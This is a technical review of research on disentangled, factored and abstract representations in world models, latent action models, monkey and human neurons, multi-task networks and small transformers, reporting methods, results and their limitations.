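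In the team's comparisons, an earlier method that separates information only by its relevance to reward sometimes treated the robot's position as noise. The Denoised MDP kept the robot and target positions and left out the background. However, *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), which proposes a competing method, describes Denoised MDPs as having higher variance and only moderate performance with distractions.

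In *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) model all four categories and how they influence one another. They prove that their method, IFactor, can identify the categories as blocks, so information from different categories stays separate, although variables within a category may be mixed. For example, the code for the curtains might mix their height and width but could not include the passing cars. This is weaker than guaranteeing one latent per factor, and the code within a block need not be abstract. The theory also implies that a policy needs all the reward-relevant variables, including uncontrollable ones such as the clouds.

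Like the earlier identifiability theorems, this guarantee depends on assumptions about how the data arise. For example, a related theorem in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) requires the latents at each step to be independent of one another once the previous state is known. An unobserved gust of wind that moved two objects at once would violate this assumption.

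Which variables are relevant also depends on the task. If the agent's next job is to make the room quieter, the radio's volume becomes essential. In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore learn which variables to select for each task and let the state grow as new factors appear. They aim to keep the variables that affect the reward, along with any that directly influence those variables one step earlier. To find these variables, the agent tries actions that should expose hidden differences, such as lifting two cubes that may have different weights.

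### CausalDreamer and changed scenes

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same four categories to a large pretrained world model similar to Dreamer 4. A frozen encoder turns each video frame into a code, and four new networks re-encode that code as four groups of latents. Only the networks for the two controllable groups receive the agent's latest action. A reward predictor takes only the two reward-relevant groups as input, and a decoder reconstructs the original code from all four. The team then fine-tunes the pretrained predictor on the new representation.

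The architecture only partly enforces the labels "controllable" and "uncontrollable". The networks for the uncontrollable groups don't receive the action, but they process the whole frame, including the robot arm that the action has just moved, and nothing in the loss stops them from encoding it. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions, and that the fine-tuned predictor lets every group use the action.

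The split by reward was tested by changing only the background in two tasks. In those tasks, 79% and 74% of the change in the code fell in the reward-irrelevant groups, compared with 44% and 46% in the original code.

The planning scores run from 0 for random actions to 1 for an expert. On ten familiar tasks, CausalDreamer averaged 0.199 and the pretrained model 0.175. A control that received the same extra training without the four groups scored 0.167, although on half as many episodes. The team also tested altered versions of six tasks without further training:

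| Task | What changed | Pretrained, before | CausalDreamer, before | Pretrained, after | CausalDreamer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a ball in a cup | Background | 0.120 | 0.172 | 0.088 | 0.175 |
| Turning an object with a finger | Background | 0.067 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.316 |
| Pushing a cube | Cube became a banana | 0.019 | 0.072 | 0.005 | 0.222 |
| First maze | Layout | 0.447 | 0.494 | 0.260 | 0.240 |
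| Second maze | Layout | 0.524 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.363 |
| Third maze | Layout | 0.568 | 0.569 | 0.647 | 0.527 |

CausalDreamer did better with new backgrounds and with the banana, but worse in all three new mazes. The new backgrounds barely affected the pretrained model, and CausalDreamer already had much of its advantage before the backgrounds changed. The best evidence of better transfer is the banana, where CausalDreamer's lead grew from 0.053 to 0.217. However, the team reports the extra-training control only for the familiar tasks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement on the altered tasks came from the groups. In four entirely new environments, neither model did meaningfully better than random.

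### Most of FactorWorld's success comes from its planner

*Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents FactorWorld, a method for separating an agent's movement from the movement of other objects. FactorWorld trains on combinations of four agent paths and four object paths in the same scene. A penalty discourages changes in the agent's part of the representation when only the object's path changes, and vice versa. Labels for positions and movements help each part keep the information it needs.

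The interference ratio is how much a part of the code changes when the thing it isn't meant to represent moves differently, divided by how much it changes when the thing it is meant to represent does. In a simple grid world, FactorWorld reduced this ratio from 0.51 to 0.13 for the agent's part of LeWM's code and from 1.21 to 0.15 for the object's part. In the CARLA driving simulator, the ratio for the other vehicles fell only from 7.38 to 6.51, so their part of the code still responded much more to the agent's car than to the vehicles themselves.

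The separated parts then help estimate the agent's position, the goal and the obstacles. FactorWorld's planner places these estimates on a map and searches for the best route. The next table compares this planner with two standard ones in the grid world. One refines random action sequences, as LeWM's planner does, and the other is beam search, which extends only the most promising sequences.

| Planner | LeWM's code | LeWM's code plus separated parts | Separated parts only |
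|---|---|---|---|
| Refining random sequences | 13.6% | 19.2% | 14.7% |
| Beam search | 14.2% | 18.3% | 14.0% |
| FactorWorld's planner | 78.8% | 82.4% | 81.2% |

Switching to FactorWorld's planner improved success by 63 to 67 percentage points, while adding the separated parts to LeWM's code improved it by only 4 to 6. However, FactorWorld's planner learns from labelled positions and uses the rules for how the agent moves, which are important advantages. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, this planner reached 99.3% success with or without the separated parts, but adding them reduced beam search's success from 78.7% to 47.1%. A code with less interference therefore does not always make planning easier.

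The designers of these methods chose how to split the representation, and they mostly tested it by varying the factor they wanted to separate. DWM was tested under different gravity, FactorWorld with independently moving objects, and CausalDreamer with new backgrounds in two of its altered tasks. These are reasonable tests of whether each method does its intended job, but they provide less evidence about changes that the designers did not anticipate. For instance, a maze's layout affects both which actions work and how much reward they bring, so it can't safely be left out of any group in the split.

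### How scene content leaks into inferred actions

All these methods learn from recordings that include the agent's actions, but most video doesn't include them. A latent action model consists of two networks trained together to infer the missing actions. The inverse model compares two consecutive frames and produces a short code, the latent action. The forward model predicts the second frame from the first frame and the latent action.

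The inverse model's input includes the frame that the forward model must predict, so the latent action can carry any information that makes prediction easier. Suppose a hand pushes a cup to the left while a shadow moves across the table. The shadow may affect more pixels than the cup, so including it in the latent action reduces the error. If a robot then reuses that action in another room, the model may add a shadow there. A smaller latent action has less room for such details, but it may make the predicted frames less accurate.

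*DiLA* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by separating a scene's structure (where things are) from its content (what they look like). The inverse model receives only the change in structure, and the forward model predicts only the next structure. Another pathway stores the content, and a decoder combines it with the structure. Including texture in the structure would make the structure harder to predict from a short action, so training favours moving texture to the content pathway.

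Both halves of this design appear to matter. Without the latent actions, textures leaked into the structure code. Removing the content pathway raised the error in predicted video from 0.263 to 0.344, even though the version without it had about five times as many parameters. The team also inferred actions from one video, applied them to a second, inferred them again and applied them back to the first. The error after this round trip was 0.343 for DiLA and 0.451 for the version without the content pathway.

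In robot control tests, after fine-tuning on recordings with real action labels, DiLA achieved 41.4% of the success of a planner using the true simulator, compared with 21.5% for AdaWorld, an earlier latent action model. The largest gain was in pressing a blue button, where success rose from 29% to 78%. But these results don't isolate the effect of disentanglement, because AdaWorld also uses a different video generator and the planning tests did not include DiLA without its content pathway.

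DiLA separates movement from appearance, which is different from separating an agent's actions from other causes of movement. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues say DiLA can't yet separate the movements of several objects. When they transferred a throwing action to a robot with nothing in its gripper, the predicted video sometimes showed the gripper itself being thrown.

### GDLAM with the video generator held fixed

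*GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the latent action itself into four groups. Each group has a limit on how much information it can carry, like the penalty in a β-VAE, and a learned mask that controls which parts of the image it can affect. Other penalties make the groups perpendicular and keep them inactive when they aren't needed. *GDLAM* reserves one group for slowly changing appearance, but training determines what the other three represent.

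The DWM paper tests its code by retraining the same video generator with latent actions from DWM, DreamDojo and MVP-LAM in turn. Of the three, only DWM divides the action into groups. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, for three sets of scenes that were absent from the final stage of training. Higher values mean that the predicted frames are closer to the real ones.

| Latent actions from | In-lab | EgoDex | DreamDojo-HV |
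|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo | 20.42 | 19.78 | 18.19 |
| MVP-LAM | 20.57 | 19.91 | 18.31 |
| GDLAM | 20.88 | 20.14 | 18.53 |

GDLAM leads DreamDojo by an average of 0.39 decibels and MVP-LAM by 0.25, equivalent to about 9% and 6% less squared error. The gains are small but consistent, and a better generator can't explain them.

The same approach helped robot policies. On SIMPLER, a simulated manipulation benchmark, policies pretrained with GDLAM's actions succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 57.3% for MVP-LAM. On a real two-armed robot with a separate policy for each of eight tasks, GDLAM scored 53.1% and DreamDojo 48.8%, a difference of seven successes in 160 attempts.

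These comparisons still don't show that disentanglement caused the improvement, because GDLAM's code also contains more information about the robot's true actions. Going from one group to four raised the code's DCI disentanglement score from 0.48 to 0.88, but it also raised the estimated information about those actions from 0.94 to 1.24 bits. The video generator also receives all four groups joined into one vector, so nothing in its design makes it use them separately.

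One of the team's variants could help to show whether GDLAM's lead comes mainly from disentanglement or from extra information. Removing the penalty that keeps the groups perpendicular reduced the DCI score from 0.88 to 0.61, but reduced the information by no more than 7%. If the same generator predicted new scenes about as well with this variant's actions, the extra information would probably be the main reason for the lead. Much worse predictions would be better evidence for disentanglement.

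## Abstract codes in brains and in networks trained on many tasks

Most of the agents and world models described so far needed something extra to make them separate factors, such as a penalty, a restricted classifier or labels. Neuroscientists have also found abstract codes in the brains of monkeys and people, where nobody added anything to encourage them. Similar codes form in artificial networks that learn many classification tasks at once, and a theorem gives conditions under which these networks must form them.

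### Reading a hidden rule from monkey neurons

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys that had learned a task with changing rules. On each trial, a monkey held down a button and saw one of four fractal patterns. It had to release the button for two of the patterns and keep holding it for the other two. Correct responses to two of the patterns earned a drink, while correct responses to the others only avoided a time-out. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules switched without warning, which reversed the correct action for every pattern and changed the reward for two of them.

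Each set of rules is a context. In the analysed trials, nothing on the screen revealed the current context, so the monkeys had to work it out from recent events. They usually got the first trial after a switch wrong. But after trying one or more patterns under the new rules, they did better than chance on patterns they had not yet seen since the switch, so they had evidently learned that the rules for all four patterns change together.

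Context, reward and correct action each have two values, and the eight trial types cover every combination. A perfectly abstract code would place these types at the corners of a box. There are 35 ways to divide eight types into two groups of four. Three of these divisions correspond to context, reward and action, and the other 32 serve as a comparison.

Bernardi and colleagues tested linear readouts on every division in two ways. The ordinary test uses different trials for training and testing, but both sets include all eight types. The second test, cross-condition generalisation, leaves whole types of trial out of training. For example, a readout might be trained to tell the contexts apart using only rewarded trials, then tested on unrewarded ones. The score is the average over all choices of which types to leave out. Johnston and Fusi use almost the same test in the berry example from the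 first section.

The neurons were in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in two parts of the prefrontal cortex. The table shows which factors had an abstract code just before a pattern appeared (when information about the previous trial was still present) and during the first second after it appeared.

| Factor | Hippocampus | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Anterior cingulate cortex |
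|---|---|---|---|
| Context, before the pattern | Abstract | Abstract | Abstract |
| Previous reward, before the pattern | Abstract | Abstract | Abstract |
| Previous action, before the pattern | Readable but not abstract | Abstract | Abstract |
| Context, after the pattern | Abstract | Readable but not abstract | Weakly abstract at most |
| Expected reward, after the pattern | Abstract | Abstract | Abstract |
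| Planned action, after the pattern | Abstract | Abstract | Abstract |

Ordinary decoding accuracy would not have revealed these differences. After a pattern appeared, readouts could identify the context from dorsolateral prefrontal neurons with about 90% accuracy, but their cross-condition accuracy was no better than chance. The code for context also changed within a trial, perhaps because the monkey had to combine context with the pattern to choose an action.

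Cross-condition accuracy for context was lower on trials that the monkeys got wrong, by 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and 7 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary accuracy also fell, by 5 to 7 points on average, but the estimates were much noisier and the drop was not significant. The difference between the two measures suggests that the arrangement of the information matters for behaviour, but the monkeys may have made mistakes partly because their neurons carried less information about context overall.

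The monkeys had practised all eight types of trial and mastered the task before the recordings began, so the combinations left out of training were new only to the readouts. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a monkey could infer the new rules without an abstract code for context, by memorising a large table of possible trial sequences.

### Mixed selectivity

Most of the recorded neurons had mixed selectivity, meaning their firing depended on several factors, and very few responded to only one. A population of mixed neurons can still have an abstract code, just as the rotated code in the first section is abstract although both of its latents change with colour and position. The abstract codes in the monkeys did not depend especially on the few specialised neurons, so a search for individual "context neurons" could miss the code for context.

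Neurons can also mix factors in a nonlinear way, so that the response to a change in colour depends on position. A moderate amount of this mixing makes a code more flexible without ruining its ability to generalise. Here is the axis-aligned code from the first section with a third latent that responds to two of the four combinations:

| Red, left | Blue, left | Red, right | Blue, right |
|---|---|---|---|
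| (0, 0, 0.3) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0.3) |

The third latent separates red-left and blue-right from the other two combinations, which no linear readout of the original square could do. Yet a colour readout trained only on shapes on the left still classifies both shapes on the right correctly if it places its boundary halfway between the two training points.

However, the direction for colour is no longer exactly the same everywhere. Changing red to blue moves the code by (1, 0, −0.3) on the left and (1, 0, 0.3) on the right, and the cosine between these steps is 0.83. Bernardi and colleagues use a similar measure, the parallelism score, which is near zero for randomly arranged codes.

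The monkeys' codes had this kind of distortion. Averaged over all 35 divisions, ordinary readouts were 70% to 75% accurate before the pattern appeared and 88% to 89% accurate afterwards. The team also constructed artificial box-shaped codes with the same cross-condition accuracy for context, reward and action. Averaged over the 35 divisions, readouts from these codes were clearly less accurate than readouts from the real neurons. The arithmetic of abstract codes therefore holds only approximately in these brain areas, but well enough for readouts of broad categories to generalise.

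Human neurons can also respond to several variables at once. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded from people using a joystick to chase virtual prey. Neurons in the hippocampus responded to mixtures of the player's own position, the positions of prey and predators, and gaze direction. But this mixing is not universal. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (2026) reports distinct groups of neurons for pictures and questions, based on recordings of 3,109 neurons in 16 patients as they answered different questions comparing pictures.

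### People who worked out the rule

Because the monkeys had trained extensively before the recordings, Bernardi's team could not observe the abstract code developing. Courellis and colleagues describe a similar experiment with people in *The shape of our thoughts*. The team recorded more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas of seventeen patients who already had electrodes implanted to monitor epileptic seizures. The patients had to learn whether each picture required a left or right response and whether it was worth 5 or 25 cents. Both depended on a context they could not observe directly.

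When patients could correctly infer the rules after a switch, neurons in the hippocampus had an abstract code for the context and the pictures. The team did not find this effect in the other five areas, whereas the monkeys' prefrontal neurons also had abstract codes. The code could appear after patients discovered the rules themselves or after the experimenters explained them.

These results connect the code to inference more directly than the monkey recordings do, because some sessions had both the code and successful inference, and others had neither. But they don't show that inference depends on the code. Patients who understood the task may also have been paying more attention, for example, and the experiment did not disrupt the code to test whether inference got worse.

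### Networks that learn many classifications

To find out what might produce such codes, Bernardi and colleagues trained an artificial network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. Of the 35 ways to divide the eight digits into two equal groups, only the two it was trained on had an abstract code in the network's last hidden layer. Ordinary readouts could still identify every division almost perfectly, so the layer retained information about the other 33 as well.

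Johnston and Fusi studied how many tasks a network must learn to form an abstract code. They passed five factors through a network that scrambled them into a code with about 200 dimensions and only about 4% of units active at a time. Readouts trained on this code using half of the range of factor values did badly on the other half. A second network then learned several yes-or-no tasks from the scrambled code. In each task, a randomly tilted flat surface in the space of factors separated yes from no, so the answer depended on several factors together.

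When trained on one task, the second network's code collapsed onto a line that kept little more than the answer. Its code became abstract when the number of tasks exceeded the number of factors. The next table shows how many tasks were needed for readouts to generalise to the untrained half, using a yes-or-no test (over 90% correct) and the stricter numerical test (*r*² over 0.8, where 1 is a perfect fit).

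| Type of training | Yes-or-no test | Numerical test |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, full range of factor values | 8 | 9 |
| One answer much more common than the other | 9 | 9 |
| Each task applies to only part of the range | 14 | 14 |
| Each example has the answer to only one task | 11 | 14 |

The number of dimensions in the answers helps explain the result. Fifteen linear tasks on five factors have 15 answers, but these are correlated because they all depend on the same five numbers. In general, the answers to *P* such tasks on *D* factors vary along roughly min(*P*, *D*) main directions. Training strengthens the part of the code that varies along these directions, which helps with many tasks at once.

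This also explains when the method fails. Johnston and Fusi created grid tasks by dividing the space of factors into cells and randomly labelling each cell yes or no. The answers to different grid tasks were almost uncorrelated, so the factors no longer summarised them well. Networks trained only on these tasks did not develop a strongly abstract code. But when a network also learned 15 linear tasks, its code stayed strongly abstract even with more than 45 grid tasks, which suggests that only some of the tasks need to be linear.

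Training a network on ten linear tasks also let it learn a new task from few examples, almost as easily as if it had received the true factor values, although the new task was also linear. Networks trained with rewards for correct answers instead of labels developed similarly abstract codes.

### How confidence reveals a position

The labels in these experiments say only which side of a boundary an example is on. Vafidis and colleagues show that noisy evidence provides more information, because a good classifier is less certain near a boundary. Their system receives *t* noisy measurements of the factors, *x*, and answers several yes-or-no questions of the form

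*c* · *x* > *b*

where *c* lists the weight of each factor and *b* sets the position of the boundary. Another function may scramble the measurements before the system receives them, provided that different measurements remain distinguishable.

Their theorem says that the system's internal state must contain an estimate of every factor if four conditions hold:

- The measurements contain some noise.
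- The boundaries are linear in the factors.
- There are at least as many questions as factors, and the boundaries between them depend on every direction in the space of factors.
- The system is optimal, which here means that its answers are the correct probabilities given the evidence.

The proof first turns each probability into a distance. The best estimate of the factors is the average measurement, *μ*. If each measurement has bell-shaped noise with standard deviation *σ*, the uncertainty about the true position has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*t* in every direction. Suppose *μ* is a distance *k* inside the "yes" side of a boundary. The correct probability of "yes" is then the share of this bell curve that lies on the same side:

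*p* = Φ(*k*√*t*/*σ*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. We can reverse the formula to get the distance from the probability:

*k* = (*σ*/√*t*) Φ⁻¹(*p*)

For example, with two factors *x*₁ and *x*₂, a noise level of *σ* = 0.2 and *t* = 16 measurements, *σ*/√*t* is 0.05. The boundaries are *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 0.1. If the system gives a probability of 0.84 that *x*₁ is above 0, its estimate of *x*₁ is about 0.05 above 0, because Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. If it gives a probability of 0.16 that *x*₂ is above 0.1, its estimate of *x*₂ is about 0.05 below 0.1. The full estimate is therefore about (0.05, 0.05).

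Tilted boundaries work too, because each distance gives one linear equation and *D* independent equations determine *D* factors. But the boundaries *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₁ = 0.1 would not be enough, because neither gives information about *x*₂. Vafidis and colleagues call the process trilateration, after the method of locating a phone from its distances to several masts.

The system computes its answers from its internal state, so any information in the answers must also be in the state. This alone doesn't make the code abstract. However, networks usually produce probabilities by passing a weighted sum of the last layer's activity through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with nearly the same shape as Φ. The weighted sum is therefore almost proportional to the distance *k*. For a probability of 0.84, the sum is 1.66, and multiplying it by 0.05 and a fixed correction of 0.59 gives 0.049, close to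 the exact distance. Since these distances are linear in the factors, a linear readout can recover the factors too.

When there are many more tasks than factors and the task boundaries are tilted at random, the directions for different factors also become perpendicular. For example, suppose two boundaries have weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) on two factors. In the space of the two weighted sums, the first factor has the direction (1, 0.8) and the second has (0, 0.6), which are 51 degrees apart. Adding a third boundary with weights (0.8, −0.6) changes these directions to (1, 0.8, 0.8) and (0, 0.6, −0.6), which are perpendicular because the overlaps from the second and third boundaries cancel. With many random boundaries, the overlaps largely cancel too.

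### Testing recurrent networks and transformers

To test the theory, Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 64 units on two factors. Each trial had 20 noisy measurements, scrambled by a fixed random network. They then froze the recurrent network and trained a linear readout to recover the factors from three quadrants, such as all combinations except those where both factors were high, and tested the readout on the fourth.

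The median *r*² was 0.96 in the new quadrant and 0.97 when the readout was trained on all four quadrants. Even a perfect system could reach only about 0.98 with 20 measurements and this much noise. As in the monkey study, the new quadrant was missing only from the readout's training, because the network had trained on all four.

Another experiment made some combinations rare for the network as well, by training it on strongly correlated factors and then testing it on the full range. The readouts still generalised very well with correlations up to 0.97, but did much worse when the correlation was perfect. The networks could therefore handle combinations that had almost never appeared in training, as long as the factors sometimes varied separately. The result is encouraging, but the test is easier than withholding a whole region, as Montero's team did with squares on the right.

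The team also trained small, single-layer transformers with the GPT-2 design on this problem alone. Once there were as many tasks as factors, these models generalised very well and their directions for different factors were nearly perpendicular. The recurrent networks needed more tasks to achieve both. In the recurrent networks, generalisation was better when the directions were closer to perpendicular.

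Vafidis and colleagues suggest that this advantage may help explain why transformers seem to understand the world well. The task may also just suit transformers. The best strategy is to average the measurements, regardless of order, and a transformer can access them all at once, while a recurrent network has to maintain a running estimate.

Adding noise during training improved generalisation to the new quadrant, even though the networks classified the training examples less accurately. Training on three tasks with more noise could work as well as training on twelve with less. The formula for *p* suggests that more noise lets a network learn about distances further from the boundary, although it makes each measurement less precise. In the example above, points 0.3 and 0.4 from a boundary both give probabilities of almost exactly 1, so the answers barely distinguish them. With four times as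 much noise, the probabilities would be 0.93 and 0.98.

Individual units in both kinds of network had mixed selectivity, like the monkeys' neurons. The recurrent networks were also sparse, with only about 10% of their units active at a time, but the transformers were not.

### How far "must" reaches

Vafidis and colleagues write that disentangled representations "must" emerge in agents that solve these tasks optimally. Optimality is a strong assumption, and they relax it only partly. If the errors in a system's answers are independent and average zero, the error in the estimated factors shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of tasks. Systematic errors may not shrink. For example, a network that has never received a blue shape on the right might give consistently wrong answers about it, and adding tasks would not necessarily help if that combination were still missing.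 The theorem assumes that the system answers correctly for every combination, so it can't explain how a system comes to handle an unseen one.

The theory also requires linear boundaries, and extends to curved ones only if they are nearly straight at the scale of the noise. Real decisions often combine factors in other ways, such as multiplying the size of a reward by its probability. In one experiment, networks that alternated between linear and multiplication tasks still developed an abstract code, with a median *r*² of 0.94 in the new quadrant, but the theorem does not guarantee this result.

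The theorem is consistent with Locatello's proof that unlabelled images can't reveal their factors, because the tasks here come with labels, and each label depends on the factors through a linear rule. These labels rule out the curved mixtures of colour and position that the earlier proof allows, but they can't distinguish colour and position from the rotated factors *u* and *v*, because a boundary that is linear in one pair is also linear in the other. If the boundaries are spread evenly across all orientations, the code will also have perpendicular directions for *u* and *v*. The theorem therefore guarantees a useful geometry, but doesn't determine which factors are the natural ones.

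A system also has to answer all the questions from the same internal state. Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network on two tasks, but on each trial they told it which task to do and asked only for that answer. One task was to say which of two factors was larger, and the other was to say whether their sum was above zero. The answers to both would have been enough to locate the factors, but the network learned a separate line of states for each task, and a readout could not recover both factors from either line.

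This limits what the theorem implies for agents that pursue one goal at a time. Vafidis and colleagues argue that a brain might keep working out the answers to tasks it has already learned, even when it acts on only one. If so, the old tasks would continue to shape the code. Whether an artificial agent does this would depend on its design and training.

The experiments also differ greatly from control tasks. The networks classified states without acting on them, and their inputs were artificial measurements, mostly of two factors, instead of images. Vafidis and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the world could be divided into factors, and that some problems can't or shouldn't be divided this way. They suggest that next-token prediction might shape a model's representation in a similar way, but their theorem doesn't cover it.

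### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

The multi-task theorem is about world models in the sense of a map of the current state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for world models in the sense of predictors, and its theorem, unlike the multi-task theorem, concerns agents that act. It applies to environments that the agent can observe completely, with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the rules stay the same over time and every state is reachable from every other.

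The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices then determine an estimate of *P* with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

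The method gives the agent goals it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, we might ask it to push a shape 100 times and let it aim for either "the shape moves more than 60 times" or "the shape moves 60 times or fewer". If the two options begin with different actions, the agent's first action reveals its choice. A competent agent will tend to choose the more likely option, so we can estimate roughly how often a push works by repeating the test with numbers other than 60, without looking inside the agent.

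When *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the maximum error is 0.24 for sequences of 11 subgoals and 0.07 for sequences of 101. An agent that can achieve longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model, even if it often fails. This makes precise an idea Zhu also mentions, that a policy can implicitly contain a model of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond fully observed environments.

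The guarantee is weak for rare events, because the error can be large compared with a very small probability. It also does not hold for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities, because it can choose the best action without its choices showing how likely that action is to work.

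The theorem doesn't require the model to be factored. It treats each state as a separate item, so "blue, left" and "blue, right" have no more in common than any other two states. Renaming all the states at random wouldn't change the guarantee. The model we recover is also a table of probabilities, which an agent's policy could determine without any internal code that resembles the table.

A factored model could still be much easier to learn, because it could apply what it learned from pushing shapes of one colour to shapes of every other colour. But the theorem assumes the agent is already competent throughout its environment, so it gives no reason to expect an agent trained on only some states to succeed in the others.

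## Transformers that represent independent processes separately

The multi-task theorem applies to systems that answer many labelled questions at once, whereas a language model learns by predicting the next token (usually a word or part of a word) in a sequence. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training is enough for a small transformer to represent the parts of its world separately.

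### Five processes behind one stream of tokens

The team generated sequences from five processes running side by side. At each step, every process emits a symbol. Three processes have three possible symbols and two have four, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. Each combination has its own token, and the transformer receives only the tokens. Tokens 12 and 300 might stand for combinations with the same symbol from the first process, but nothing in the input shows this.

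Each three-symbol process also has three hidden states. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.15 each. It then emits the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.6, or either of the other symbols with probability 0.2 each. Someone who sees only the symbols can't be sure of the state, but can work out the probability of each one. These probabilities are called a belief state. If the belief state starts at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), seeing the symbol that matches the first state changes it to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and seeing it again changes it to (0.73, 0.13, 0.13).

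A belief state contains everything the past reveals about the future, so an ideal predictor needs nothing else. The three probabilities add up to 1, so two numbers specify them, and all possible belief states form a triangle. The four-symbol processes have no finite list of hidden states, but two numbers also summarise their past. In 2024, Shai and other co-authors found that a transformer trained on a single process arranges its activity in the same pattern as the belief states, which is known as belief-state geometry.

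A transformer can store its beliefs about five three-state processes in two ways. A joint code has a probability for every combination of states. There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so it needs 242 dimensions. A factored code stores the belief about each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

The factored code loses nothing if the beliefs about the processes are independent, because multiplying them gives the probability of any combination of states, as in Barlow's factorial codes. But if two processes are always in the same state as each other, we can't infer this from their separate probabilities.

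The factored code loses nothing if the processes start out independent and remain independent once we know the observed tokens. Each belief *b*ₙ can then be updated without the others:

new *b*ₙ ∝ *b*ₙ *T*ₙ(token)

Here *T*ₙ(token) is a table of the probabilities that process *n* moves from one state to another and emits its part of the token. One process may still influence another through the symbols it emits, because the token reveals them.

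Shai and colleagues propose that transformers have an inductive bias towards the factored code, even when the joint code would give better predictions. They call this the factored world hypothesis.

### Eleven dimensions instead of 242

The main model had four layers and a design like GPT-2's. Accounting for 95% of the variance in its last-layer activity took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. The factored code would need 10. The joint code would need 135, fewer than its full 242, because some of its dimensions vary very little. Linear readouts could recover the beliefs about all five processes.

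This model represented each token with 120 numbers, so it had no room for the full joint code. A larger version with 480 numbers had room but still used the factored code.

To see how the beliefs were arranged, the team varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed, and found the directions in which the activity changed. The two main directions for each process became nearly perpendicular to those for the others. The dimensions used by each process added up to 14, and all five together used 12, so the processes shared few dimensions.

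The separation begins in the token embedding, the table that gives each token its initial list of numbers. After training, the 432 lists varied in only about 12 directions. Representing each process's symbol separately requires 12, because the three processes with three symbols need two dimensions each and the two with four symbols need three each (3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12). The transformer learned which tokens share a symbol from how the tokens follow one another.

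The form of the output may encourage a factored code. When the processes are independent given the past, the log-probability of a token is a sum:

log *p*(token) = log *p*(symbol 1) + … + log *p*(symbol 5)

A transformer's output layer scores each token with a weighted sum of the final activity, so it can easily add up contributions from five separate parts. The sigmoid in the multi-task theorem has a similar role.

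The result also held when the processes formed a chain, where the rules of each later process depended on a symbol emitted earlier in the chain. It held only partly for recurrent networks. A plain recurrent network with 32 units needed about 10 dimensions, like the transformer, but one with 64 units needed about 16. LSTMs, a more elaborate recurrent design, spread their activity over extra dimensions even with 32 units. A plain recurrent network with 256 units was large enough to represent the joint code, but its representation stayed much closer to the factored one.

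These experiments don't test unseen combinations of symbols. Each training step used 25,000 sequences of eight tokens, which contain 175,000 pairs of neighbouring tokens. Only 186,624 different pairs are possible, so training covered them many times. Most complete sequences were new to the model, but the symbols in them had already occurred together.

### When the factored code predicts worse

To test for a bias toward the factored code, the team needed data for which that code is not the best choice. They replaced some tokens with random ones, without marking which. This links the beliefs about the processes, because a genuine token gives information about all of them and a random token gives none.

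For example, suppose two processes each have two possible states, A and B. A genuine token would show that both are in state A, while a random token would leave every combination equally likely. If the observer thinks the token is as likely to be random as genuine, these are the correct probabilities and the ones a factored code would give:

| | Both in A | First in A, second in B | First in B, second in A | Both in B |
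|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Factored | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.063 |

The factored code has the right probability for each process (0.75 for state A) but not for the combinations.

The team randomised between 0.1% and 50% of tokens. In every case, the transformer's activity shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, although using more dimensions would have allowed better predictions. With up to 5% noise, the activity stayed close to the factored code. With more noise, it gradually expanded, but even at 50% it ended up looking more like the factored code than the joint one.

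Shai and colleagues interpret this as a genuine preference for factoring. It may also reflect a more general pattern, in which models first learn whatever reduces the error most and make finer corrections later. Both explanations predict the same order here, because the separate beliefs provide most of the predictive benefit. A task in which the links between processes mattered more than the processes themselves would help to distinguish the two explanations.

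### Two agents that respond to each other

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) later extended the theory to processes that influence each other. Its "agents" are simple automata with hidden states. Each agent's output is the other's next input and determines which rules the other follows. An observer who sees both outputs can keep a separate belief about each agent without losing any information, provided the beliefs start out independent.

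The team also proves that any pair of sequences can be described as two agents in such a loop. The framework is therefore very general, but describing data this way doesn't show that two real agents produced it. Some processes can be divided in several ways, and the team leaves open which division a transformer would use.

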